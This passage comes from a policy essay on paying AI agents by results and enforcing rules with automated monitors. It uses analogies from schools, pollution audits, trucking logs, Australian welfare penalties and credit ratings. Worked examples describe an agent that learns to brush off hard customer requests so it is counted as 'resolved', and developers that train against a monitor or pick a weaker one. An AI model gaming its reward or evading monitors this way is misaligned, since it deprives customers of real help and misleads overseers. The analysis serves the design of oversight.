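Schools face a similar incentive when officials judge them by how many pupils pass a test. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and three pupils are on course to score 30, 57 and 85. Extra lessons would teach each of them enough to gain five points, but only the second pupil's lessons would increase the number of passes.

Koning and Heinrich summarise two American studies of this in schools. In Chicago, Neal and Schanzenbach found that a focus on proficiency standards left out pupils far below or far above the standard. Those in between are sometimes called "bubble kids". Figlio and Rouse found that Florida schools under pressure to get more pupils above a minimum score neglected higher achievers and concentrated on lower-scoring pupils, and on the subjects and year groups that the state tested.

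Neglecting the strongest pupils isn't parking in the usual sense, because they will pass anyway. The weakest pupils, like the person who has been out of work for 15 years, could make real progress and still not count as a success. In Florida the pass mark was low enough for weaker pupils to benefit, so who is neglected depends partly on where the mark is set.

### A hard question and a short answer

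A "resolved" verdict is also a pass mark, and an AI agent can park a customer within a single conversation. Suppose a shopper writes to the shoe shop because the courier left a parcel, paid for partly with a gift card, with a neighbour who has since moved away. To sort this out, the agent has to check the courier's record, the card and the shop's refund policy. A proper attempt costs the developer 90 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. The agent could instead send a couple of short messages telling the shopper to ask the courier, which costs 5 cents. After that, 40% of shoppers give up and the rest ask for a human.

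If the developer earns $2 whenever a shopper goes silent without complaining, as under Salesforce's rules, its expected profit is:

- proper attempt: 60% × $2 − $0.90 = $0.30
- short answer: 40% × $2 − $0.05 = $0.75

The short answer pays more than twice as much and helps nobody. This is worse than parking in the employment programmes, where a contractor normally earned nothing for a neglected client who stayed out of work. Here, neglect can itself produce the result the shop pays for. This can happen without the developer intending it. If the developer tunes the agent to earn as much as possible per dollar of computing power, the agent may learn to give short answers to hard questions.

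A second check, such as the language model that Zendesk uses after 72 hours, can make the proper attempt pay better than the short answer. If the model passed every real success but also a quarter of the conversations in which shoppers gave up, the short answer would earn only 15 cents, less than the proper attempt. If it passed more than about 44% of those conversations, the short answer would pay better again.

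### What a log would need to record

A transcript alone may not show parking, because a two-line reply is exactly right for many questions. The British case-file checks had a similar problem, since a record of little contact meant little without knowing who still needed help. To detect parking, the shop would need records of:

- how difficult the request looked from the shopper's first message, as judged by someone other than the developer and before anyone knew the outcome;
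- what the agent did about it, including the orders it looked up, the computing time it used and any attempts that failed, which a monitor might otherwise count as safe;
- how the conversation ended, distinguishing a shopper who said thanks from one who closed the window or simply stopped replying;
- what the shopper did over the next few weeks, such as phoning the shop or disputing the payment with a bank.

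The last of these may be in the shop's own systems and not the developer's, so the shop would have to match them up.

With these records, the shop could compare hard and easy requests before and after it started paying by result. Suppose the agent's average stayed at four steps on easy requests but fell from 12 to five on hard ones. That would suggest parking, although a better model might also need fewer steps. If the share of shoppers with hard requests who phoned the shop within two weeks also rose from 15% to 35%, a better model would be an unlikely explanation.

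The shop should be careful with average time to resolution. It can fall because the agent has given up on slow cases, as in the Dutch test, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement.

Even a complete log can't show whether a better attempt would have helped the shoppers who gave up. To estimate that, the shop could send one in 50 hard requests, chosen at random, straight to an employee and compare the share of shoppers in each group who had to contact the shop again about the same problem.

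## Enforcement without human discretion

Checking cases by hand costs an operator money, and a regulator has to pay officials to decide whether each flag deserves a fine. A mechanical rule avoids most of that expense, which is the most obvious reason to want one. The full case for automatic penalties rests on several premises:

- **Low cost.** A person who takes ten minutes to read a log, at $40 an hour, costs $6.67 per case. A monitor might cost a few cents.
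- **Certainty.** In the earlier identity-check example, a 10% chance of detection called for a fine above $3. With a 90% chance, 34 cents is enough.
- **Speed.** The developer can learn of a violation the same day and fix the agent before it repeats the mistake thousands of times.
- **Resistance to bribery.** Nobody can offer a program money or a better job.
- **Equal treatment.** The same log should get the same verdict whichever company built the agent.

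### Cheaper compliance

Rules also cost money to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. They expect AI agents to take over much of this work, such as testing other AI systems, watching for security incidents, writing required reports and corresponding with regulators. A given level of safety would then cost less. The two say they are on opposite sides of the debate about how strictly to regulate AI, so the argument doesn't depend on favouring strict regulation.

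They don't expect the cost to fall to zero, because people will still have to guard the data centre and probe models by hand in some safety tests. Automation also can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer releases a model's weights.

There is also a problem of timing, because a government might impose a costly rule years before the software that makes it cheap exists. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", which would delay a rule until the software is ready. Their example is a fine for exporting, without authorisation, the weights of a model that would greatly help a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists that meets these conditions:

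- it can tell whether the law covers a given model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each;
- all the regulated firms can get it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- it produces a summary that a person can easily interpret and review.

The numbers are only illustrations. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could bring a rule into force too late if the dangerous capability arrives before the compliance software. They also warn that a malicious developer could use the evaluation system as a training signal to build the kind of model the law is meant to control. A developer could train against a payment monitor in the same way, and wider access to the monitor would make this easier.

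O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding firms that properly use approved compliance software, perhaps with fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the law. Firms that gave the software misleading information, or manipulated it to get a passing result, would lose this protection. But the regulator would have to detect this, and fewer inspections would make that harder.

The paper is a better argument for automatic checking than for automatic punishment. It contains no proposal for a fine that follows directly from a monitor's output. In the sample law, an official decides whether the software is good enough, and people can review its output.

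### Air-pollution monitors in China

Some of the best evidence that automation makes it harder for officials to cheat comes from China, where the central government relied on cities to report their own air pollution. It began introducing automatic monitors in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported pollution just before and just after the day each city switched to automated monitoring. The air is unlikely to change suddenly on that day, so a jump in the figures points to a change in reporting. Across 654 of these comparisons, known as regression discontinuity designs, reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new figures were right, the old ones had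 been about 26% too low.

Differences between the old and new instruments could account for part of the jump. But Greenstone and colleagues also found that underreporting was greater in poorer cities, which instruments alone wouldn't obviously explain. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so some of them had probably gone without protection they would have bought had the earlier figures been accurate.

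This supports the premise about bribery, or at least about officials who misreport the numbers. It doesn't show that automatic fines improve conduct, because the 35% is a change in what the government knew, not in air quality. A developer also has more influence over its monitor than a city official has over an air sensor, because the developer trains the agent that writes much of the transcript.

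### Electronic logs in American trucks

The United States limits how many hours truck drivers may work, to prevent accidents caused by fatigue. On 18 December 2017 the Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all large trucks to carry electronic devices that record those hours and are harder to falsify than paper logbooks. It had estimated that the change would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

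Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the researchers used eight of them as a comparison group for the smaller companies that had waited. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* summarises the results, which draw on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018:

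- Companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules.
- The same companies had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely.
- Crashes among small companies didn't fall relative to the large ones, and may have risen.

The likely explanation is that many drivers earn more by covering more miles. Suppose a driver used to work 12 hours but record 11, covering 720 miles at 60 miles an hour. Once the device holds the driver to 11 hours, covering the same distance requires averaging more than 65 miles an hour. Criminologists call this offence displacement, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts it when one part of a job is measured and another is not. Here the unmeasured part was probably the more dangerous, because research links unsafe driving to fatal crashes much more strongly than it links fatigue to them.

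The evidence is less clear on crashes than on violations. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents, unsafe driving behavior, says report* gives national weekly averages from an early version of the research: 1,717 truck crashes before the mandate, 1,912 during about three months of light enforcement, and 1,703 afterwards. The light period fell mostly in winter, so bad weather could explain some of the rise. The comparison with large companies accounts for weather better, but a firm with one truck differs from a firm with thousands in many other ways.

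Human enforcement still mattered, because reliable records apparently did more good when officials acted on them. According to Supply Chain Dive, the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own article in MHL News, reports that the most serious hours violations fell by roughly 36% at first and by more than 50% once strict enforcement began.

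An AI developer could respond as the drivers did. If a monitor reliably flags improper refunds but cannot tell whether the agent gave correct advice about a product, the developer may spend less on improving the advice and more on preventing improper refunds. The flag count would then fall because the agent was in fact making fewer improper refunds.

### Random inspections in India

Inspecting everyone equally can waste inspectors' time. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random rather than to the plants its officials suspected most, and compliance rose only slightly.

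The experiment was a success by the usual administrative measures. An abstract of the 2014 version by Duflo and colleagues reports that plants in the group were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, with emissions around five times the standard. The average inspection in this group imposed only about half the usual cost on plants, by Duflo and colleagues' estimate at the time, because a smaller share of visits reached the worst offenders.

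When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. These might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That estimate comes from simulations with a model they fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result, but both support the same conclusion.

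A monitor that reads every log removes the need to choose which ones to inspect. It might also provide the kind of information the Indian officials lacked. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The study therefore partly supports automated measurement, but it gives weaker support to automated punishment, because people still have limited time to investigate what the monitor finds and do better by starting with the worst cases.

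Discretion also has risks, because officials can use it to spare those they should inspect. The Chinese cities give reason to be wary of trusting local officials. The Indian regulator seems to have used its discretion well on average, but another regulator might not.

### When most fines are wrong

A monitor that checks everything has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the shoe shop's agent carries out 10,000 tasks and breaks a rule in 1% of them. The monitor catches 90% of the violations but also flags 5% of the clean tasks:

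- 100 violations × 90% = 90 correct flags
- 9,900 clean tasks × 5% = 495 false flags

If every flag triggers a fine, the developer pays 585 fines, and about 85% of them are wrong, even though the monitor judges about 95% of all tasks correctly. Clean tasks outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on clean tasks produces more false flags than there are violations. The table shows how the result depends on the agent and the monitor.

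| Tasks that break a rule | Violations caught | Clean tasks flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of fines that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 98% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 10% |

The first three rows use the same monitor. The share of wrong fines rises as the agent improves, so the most careful developers have the most reason to resent the system. The fourth row uses the 1% error rates from O'Keefe and Frazier's sample law. They set those limits for deciding whether a law covers a model, but the arithmetic is the same for any rare event, and half of the fines would still be wrong. To reduce wrong fines to a tenth of the total without catching more violations, the monitor would have to flag only one clean task in a thousand.

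Flagging some clean tasks hardly weakens deterrence. With a $10 fine, the developer pays an average of $9 for a violation and 50 cents for a clean task, so avoiding a violation saves it $8.50. If the monitor never flagged clean tasks, the saving would be $9.

The harm comes from the 50 cents, which is in effect a tax on every clean task. The false fines total $4,950, more than five times the $900 in correct ones. If the developer makes 40 cents per task before fines, it now loses money even if its agent never breaks a rule. It may withdraw from the work or raise its price, in which case the shop pays back what it collects in fines.

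The tax also varies with the type of task. Suppose the monitor flags 2% of clean conversations in English but 15% of clean ones in Polish, perhaps because it has seen less Polish. The tax is then 20 cents on an English conversation and $1.50 on a Polish one. The developer might stop serving Polish shoppers even though its agent treats them just as carefully. Applying the same rule to everyone doesn't ensure equal treatment if the monitor wrongly flags one group more often.

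In theory, the shop could pay the developer an extra 50 cents per task whatever the verdict. This would cancel the tax on average and keep almost all of the deterrence. But the shop would need a good estimate of the false-flag rate, and a flat payment would still leave the developer $1.30 worse off on a clean Polish conversation than on a clean English one.

### The cost of a second look

The shop could have an employee check each flag before charging anything. At ten minutes a flag, checking all 585 flags would take 97.5 hours and cost $3,900, or about $43 for each real violation. That may be more than catching a violation is worth, but reading all 10,000 logs would take about 1,667 hours and cost about $67,000. A monitor can therefore save most of the cost of human enforcement even if people make every decision about fines.

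Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly uphold 10% of the false flags and wrongly dismiss 10% of the correct ones, about 50 false fines and 81 correct ones remain, so 38% of the fines are still wrong. A second monitor would be cheaper. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 23% of the fines both monitors agreed on would be wrong. But two programs that read the same transcript are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

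Reviewing only the flags that the developer appeals can cost more in total than checking every flag beforehand, because the developer first has to find out which flags are wrong. Suppose it costs the developer $7 to check a flag and, if necessary, file an appeal. At a fine of $2, the developer will just pay, and the shop will keep $990 that it shouldn't have. At $10, the developer gains by checking all 585 flags, which costs $4,095, and the shop then spends another $3,300 reviewing 495 appeals. Together they spend almost twice what the shop would have spent on checking every flag itself.

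Appeals also leave the ten missed violations untouched, because the developer has no reason to mention them.

### Australia's automated jobseeker penalties

In Australia, people who receive unemployment benefit must apply for jobs, attend appointments and meet other requirements. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, sets penalties for those who don't. For most jobseekers, a private employment-service provider sets the requirements and records a demerit for each failure without a valid reason. After repeated demerits, and an assessment of whether they can meet their requirements, people may enter the "penalty zone". There the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third leads to cancellation, a four-week wait and a new application.

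An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, first considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse, so the rule wasn't fully mechanical. Once the official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, software cancelled the payment immediately.

Until April 2022 the law matched the software, because it required officials to impose the penalty at that point. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so officials could spare someone if a penalty was not appropriate, for example because the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the agencies had not changed the software or their procedures, which left officials no step at which to use this discretion, and that the cancellations were therefore unlawful.

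The mistake lasted more than two years. The employment department drafted the change. Its policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" but raised no further concerns after the department said no process would need to change. Both agencies' quality checks missed the problem, which is not very surprising, since testing whether software follows its specification won't reveal that the specification is out of date.

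The department's head stopped these cancellations on 4 July 2024, but another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a related section of the law. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte completed a review of the whole computer system and could not give assurance about the integrity of its decisions.

Regulators that automate fines for AI developers could face a legal obstacle if the law lets an official choose whether to impose a penalty, because software that always imposes it removes that choice. The Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating such choices, because Australian courts haven't settled whether an official must make each of them in person. Two companies have more freedom to agree on an automatic charge, since neither normally has a legal duty to consider whether a penalty suits the other's circumstances.

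A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), illustrates what a human check can catch. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the penalty zone. After talking to the jobseekers, officials rejected 27% of these reports, or about 4,900. In 21% of the rejected cases, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another 21%, the person had confused the requirement with a similar one or mistaken the date, time or place. In 7%, there had been no failure.

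The 27% is more useful as evidence about the limits of records than as a measure of software error, because most of these errors began with people at the providers. A log shows that someone missed an appointment but may not show that they were ill. In a separate set of 3,820 assessments, officials found that 51% of jobseekers weren't capable of meeting the requirements in their plans. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was information that the person had only just disclosed. A more accurate monitor using the same records would also have missed that information.

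The errors did more harm because suspensions were immediate. When a provider reported a failure by someone in the penalty zone, the system suspended their payment before any official had heard their explanation. People outside the penalty zone had five business days to respond. The Ombudsman called the immediate suspension unfair and recommended giving everyone the five days. Someone living on a benefit below the poverty line may be unable to buy food while they wait for a mistake to be corrected, but an AI developer can usually wait for a refund of a mistaken fine.

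Appeals can also be slow. In *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish*, O'Donovan (2026) describes the case of Mr R. Officials granted his claim for unemployment benefit on 21 July 2025, then cancelled it two days later because he hadn't entered into a job plan within 28 days of an interview. The tribunal didn't decide the case until 16 July 2026, almost a year later. The case fell under a different rule from the one the Ombudsman examined.

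The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of them, but an average of 16% of people using the employment service. The software cancelled payments in the same way for everyone, which didn't correct the difference but suggests that it presumably arose earlier, from the requirements themselves, the providers' decisions or people's circumstances.

By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 of the 964 a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reported that the government had announced far more, A$44 million, to fix the process, largely for human decision-makers who would consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. That sum also covers software repairs and some compensation, so it can't be used to calculate the cost of each decision.

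DEWR, the employment department, said in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that it would not resume reducing or cancelling payments until it could clearly demonstrate that the process complied with the law. In October 2026 it decided to resume. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) gives the restart date as 26 October and reports that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the rules in a single year before the pause. According to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026), welfare groups had urged the government to drop the plan because of unresolved legal concerns and inadequate safeguards.

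The 964 cases came from only one section of the law. When part of the system restarted, the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

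## The incentives of those who own, pay for and rely on the monitor

Nobody at the Australian agencies profited from the unlawful cancellations, yet the error lasted more than two years. An automated rule is even harder to correct if someone gains from its mistakes.

Someone has to run the monitor, pay for it, decide which scores cost the developer money, and act on the results. The table shows what each party may gain from a monitor that passes too much, from one that flags too much, and from never learning which error it makes.

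| Role | Lenient monitor | Harsh monitor | Unexamined monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, who builds and runs it | repeat business from developers | sales to operators who want smaller bills | no spending on tests |
| Payer | if a developer: more payments, fewer fines | if an operator: smaller bills, more fines to collect | a cheaper monitor |
| Threshold-setter | fewer disputes to handle | more revenue, if it keeps the fines | no need to defend the threshold |
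| User of the verdict | good results to show a manager or regulator | grounds for demanding a discount | no need to check the work itself |

Developers and operators often disagree about how strict a monitor should be, which gives each a reason to check on the other. But everyone listed in the table saves money by not testing the monitor. The shopper whose refund never came would gain the most from a test but has none of these roles.

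One company can hold several of them, as Zendesk does. Control of the threshold alone can be worth a lot. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 conversations on a scale of 0 to 100, and the shoe shop pays $2 for each one that scores at least 70. If 400 conversations reach 70 and 520 reach 60, lowering the threshold to 60 adds $240 to the bill without any change to the software or the agent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

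The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

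Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with the state regulator, which ran alongside the inspection experiment in the previous section. They took 473 plants and changed the rules for about half of them, chosen at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor's fee, 45,000 rupees, came from a central pool instead of from the plant.
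3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. Repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. A reading just under the limit passes and attracts less suspicion than a very low one.

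Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. The problem was therefore mostly the ordinary system rather than a few dishonest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest auditor. Officials threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in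 less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. It shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those extreme readings were real. They can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but no randomised comparison confirms this. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

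A developer that picks and pays for its own monitor is in much the same position as the Gujarat plants that hired their own auditors. Repeat checks should be easier for AI because a reviewer can reread the same log, whereas the colleges that rechecked the plants had to take fresh samples days later. However, the trial did not test automatic penalties. The plants cleaned up because they expected officials to read the reports and act on them.

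### Credit ratings in financial rules

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Regulators have often used ratings to decide how much capital a bank or insurer must hold to cover losses on a bond. The agency's analysts use their judgement to choose a rating, but the regulator's rule then converts it into a capital requirement almost mechanically, without a decision by anyone at the regulator.

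After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, asked governments to remove credit ratings from their rules wherever possible. Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) warns of "cliff effects", in which a downgrade past some threshold leads many institutions to sell the same bonds at once. It also advises against contracts in which a downgrade automatically triggers a large demand for collateral. Similarly, if many operators used one monitor, a software update that shifted its scores could change all their payments on the same day.

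The FSB also complained that banks and investors had let their own ability to assess borrowers weaken. If the official rule accepts a rating, an investor that does its own research pays for it and still faces the same capital requirement. An operator whose contract makes the monitor's verdict final has just as little reason to read transcripts.

By 2014 the United States and the European Union had passed laws to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, but FSB (2014) found that private contracts, investment mandates and collateral agreements still relied on ratings. Very few countries had proposed an alternative measure of creditworthiness. The FSB also warned against replacing ratings with a handful of other indicators, because everyone would then follow those instead. Replacing one payment monitor with another carries the same risk.

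State insurance regulators in the US still rely on credit ratings. They coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which converts each rating agency's ratings into its own risk categories. More than 152,000 securities depended on agency ratings in 2024. In a proposal for reform, NAIC (2026) calls its current practice "blind reliance", because each agency supplies the conversion table for its own ratings and nobody checks that the tables are equivalent.

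Insurers can also pay for a private letter rating, which the agency doesn't publish. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew about tenfold after 2017, to $478 billion in 2025. Insurers say they use these ratings to keep sensitive information private. Critics suspect them of rating shopping, or looking for the agency that will give the best grade.

Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, tested these explanations using a reform of capital charges that the NAIC proposed in 2017, which raised some insurers' requirements more than others'. The insurers facing larger increases turned to private ratings more than the others did. If privacy were the motive, both groups should have turned to them equally. Privately rated bonds also paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable bonds with public ratings, about the usual gap between bonds three rating steps apart.

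Part of that gap compensates buyers for holding bonds that are hard to sell. But the default rate was also about 0.5 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds than for public bonds with the same rating, though this estimate is imprecise because only 64 privately rated bonds defaulted. Drexler and Polacek found that interest rates already reflected the extra risk of default. Buyers had demanded more interest on the riskier bonds, so they evidently hadn't trusted the ratings. The capital charge still followed the rating, so insurers could hold the riskier bonds with only the capital required for safer ones.

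Earlier studies found that ratings were more cautious when investors paid for them than when borrowers did, presumably because investors want to know the risk. Here investors paid and the ratings were apparently still inflated, because a good rating reduced the investors' own capital charge. Similarly, an operator can't ensure that a monitor is strict just by paying for it. If an insurer based the shoe shop's premium on the monitor's verdicts, the shop would gain from leniency, as the developer does.

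A study by researchers at Columbia Business School also found that private ratings understate risk. According to Institutional Investor, the study estimates that life insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital a year, which is less than 1% of their privately rated holdings. KBRA's *Private Credit*, subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing", challenges the study's interpretation, but KBRA is a rating agency and has a commercial interest in the answer.

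Regulators are now restoring some human judgement through a new procedure that lets them review ratings they consider unreasonable. According to an NAIC brief, NAIC staff can flag and pause a rating but can't override it on their own, and insurers get notice and a right of appeal. KBRA (2026) reported in June that the procedure had missed its planned January start, but later NAIC minutes record it as operational.

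The NAIC's broader proposal would test the agencies themselves, partly by looking for bonds whose interest rates are out of line with their ratings. The NAIC could eventually stop accepting an agency's ratings. At a meeting in August 2026, industry representatives asked for more transparency and better protection against unfair decisions, and the working group ordered a revised draft, according to Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Report*. Sixteen years after the FSB's principles, the regulators are still working out how to check ratings that already have financial consequences under their rules.

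### Overseers who keep the fines

A city that installs a camera at a traffic light wants fewer drivers to run the red. If it also keeps the fines, it loses money when drivers stop. Suppose the camera costs $1,000 a day and each ticket brings in $100. With a three-second yellow light, 40 drivers a day run the red and the city clears $3,000. With a four-second yellow, drivers have more time to stop, so only ten run the red and the city breaks even. The road safety department would prefer four seconds, but the finance department might prefer three. A company that ran the camera for a share of each fine would also prefer three.

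The tickets would look valid in an audit, because every driver did cross on red. The numbers are invented, and a city may well choose the safer setting anyway because drivers vote. A developer has no vote at the shoe shop, but it can refuse to renew the contract.

False flags also bring in income. If the shop keeps the $10 fines in the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, fixing the false flags would reduce its income from $5,850 to $900. The shop would probably pay for that repair only if it cared a good deal about fairness or about keeping the developer.

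However, an overseer funded by fines has good reason to stop developers from hiding violations. In the worked example of care and gaming, with separate costs, the fine that raises the most money under the original monitor is about $3.85, and it brings in $192. Under the monitor that is harder to game, that fine is $10 and brings in $500, so the overseer would have good reason to pay for the upgrade. Under both monitors, the fine that raises the most money is a quarter higher than the one that does the most good. With the original monitor, setting the higher fine reduces the net gain only from about $62 to $58. The temptation to leave false flags uncorrected therefore looks more serious than the temptation to set fines too high.

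### A model of developer, operator and regulator

An operator can also fail to check a monitor because it has no alternative to switch to. Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, using a model of an AI vendor (the developer here), its customer (the operator) and a regulator.

1. The developer chooses its auditability, *t*, which is how easily outsiders can get evidence about its system, and its mitigation, *e*, which is how much it does to prevent harm.
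2. The operator buys if *t* reaches a required minimum. It then chooses how much monitoring, *m*, to do.
3. Harm occurs with probability *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the risk without any mitigation. The chance that usable evidence emerges is *p* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*), so it rises with both auditability and monitoring. *α* and *β* measure how much each one helps.

The developer wants to make this as large as possible:

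*B* − cost of auditability − cost of mitigation − *F* × (*θ* − *e*) × (*p* + *Δ*)

*B* is what the developer gains from the sale, *F* is the scale of the penalty, and *Δ* is the extra exposure from independent audits, which the developer can't block.

Once auditability (*t*) reaches the minimum, the operator buys. Any more would cost the developer money, make a penalty more likely and win no more sales, so the developer stops at the minimum. This result depends heavily on the operator treating auditability as pass or fail. If operators paid more for better logs, some developers would presumably offer more than the rules require.

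The operator monitors because evidence of harm helps it get compensation or threaten to leave. That threat is weak if leaving is expensive, for instance because the operator has built its software around one developer's tools. In the model, the share of the harm that the operator can recover with good evidence is *δ*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the cost of switching and *δ* is the share it could recover if switching were free. If *δ* is 1, the operator recovers half of the harm when *s* is 1 and a tenth when *s* is 9. Locked-in operators therefore monitor less, so less evidence emerges and the developer has less reason to prevent harm.

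Burnat and Davidson work through an example in which the risk without mitigation is 0.6, the minimum auditability is 0.2 and most other values are 1.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audits (*Δ*) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

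The developer's paperwork looks the same in all these settings because auditability stays at 0.2. Easier switching more than triples the operator's monitoring, but monitoring starts so low that harm falls by only about 27%.

The drop to zero in the last row comes entirely from the audits. Audits of that strength would eliminate harm even at a switching cost of 9, and a *Δ* of about 0.42 would be enough. A *Δ* of 1 is very strong because audits alone lead the developer to expect to pay the full penalty for every harm, compared with only about 21% of it in the first row. The zero also depends on the assumption that enough mitigation can remove the risk completely.

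The operator stops monitoring in the last row because there is no harm left to find, but a real shoe shop couldn't know that without monitoring.

Burnat and Davidson present these values as an illustration and did not fit them to data. Their model has one developer, with no competitors and no reputation to protect, and all the evidence in it is genuine. They caution that an audit can become a formality, in which case it adds almost nothing to *Δ*. Gujarat's ordinary audits were an example, since the law required them every year and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality.

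### Reporting incidents and choosing a sensitive monitor

Burnat and Davidson also consider a duty to report incidents, which in their model always makes the developer more careful. But they treat the share of incidents that reach the regulator as fixed, even though a developer that pays for each report has a reason to file fewer.

Suppose the shop's agent sends one shopper's address to another, the monitor misses it and the developer notices. The fine is $10,000, and there is a 10% chance that someone else will find out. If the rule charges the same fine either way, reporting costs the developer $10,000 and silence costs $1,000 on average. Doubling the fine widens the gap from $9,000 to $18,000. The developer saves money by reporting only if

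fine for a reported incident < detection probability × fine for a concealed one

With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine for concealment would have to be more than ten times the fine for a reported incident. A higher fine may still prevent some leaks. No one can tell from the number of reports whether it has, because that number falls both when there are fewer leaks and when developers stay quiet.

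Fines can also lead a developer to choose a worse monitor. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 100 times a month, and the developer can buy a monitor that catches 50 violations or, for the same price, one that catches 90. Each violation caught lets the developer fix a fault, which is worth $6 to it. Without fines, the better monitor is worth $240 more. With a $10 fine for each flag, it also brings $400 more in fines, so the developer is $160 better off with the monitor that misses half the violations. Any fine above $6 has this effect. The developer could use the better monitor privately and connect the weaker one to the billing system, but it would then hold a record of undisclosed violations that might come out in a lawsuit.

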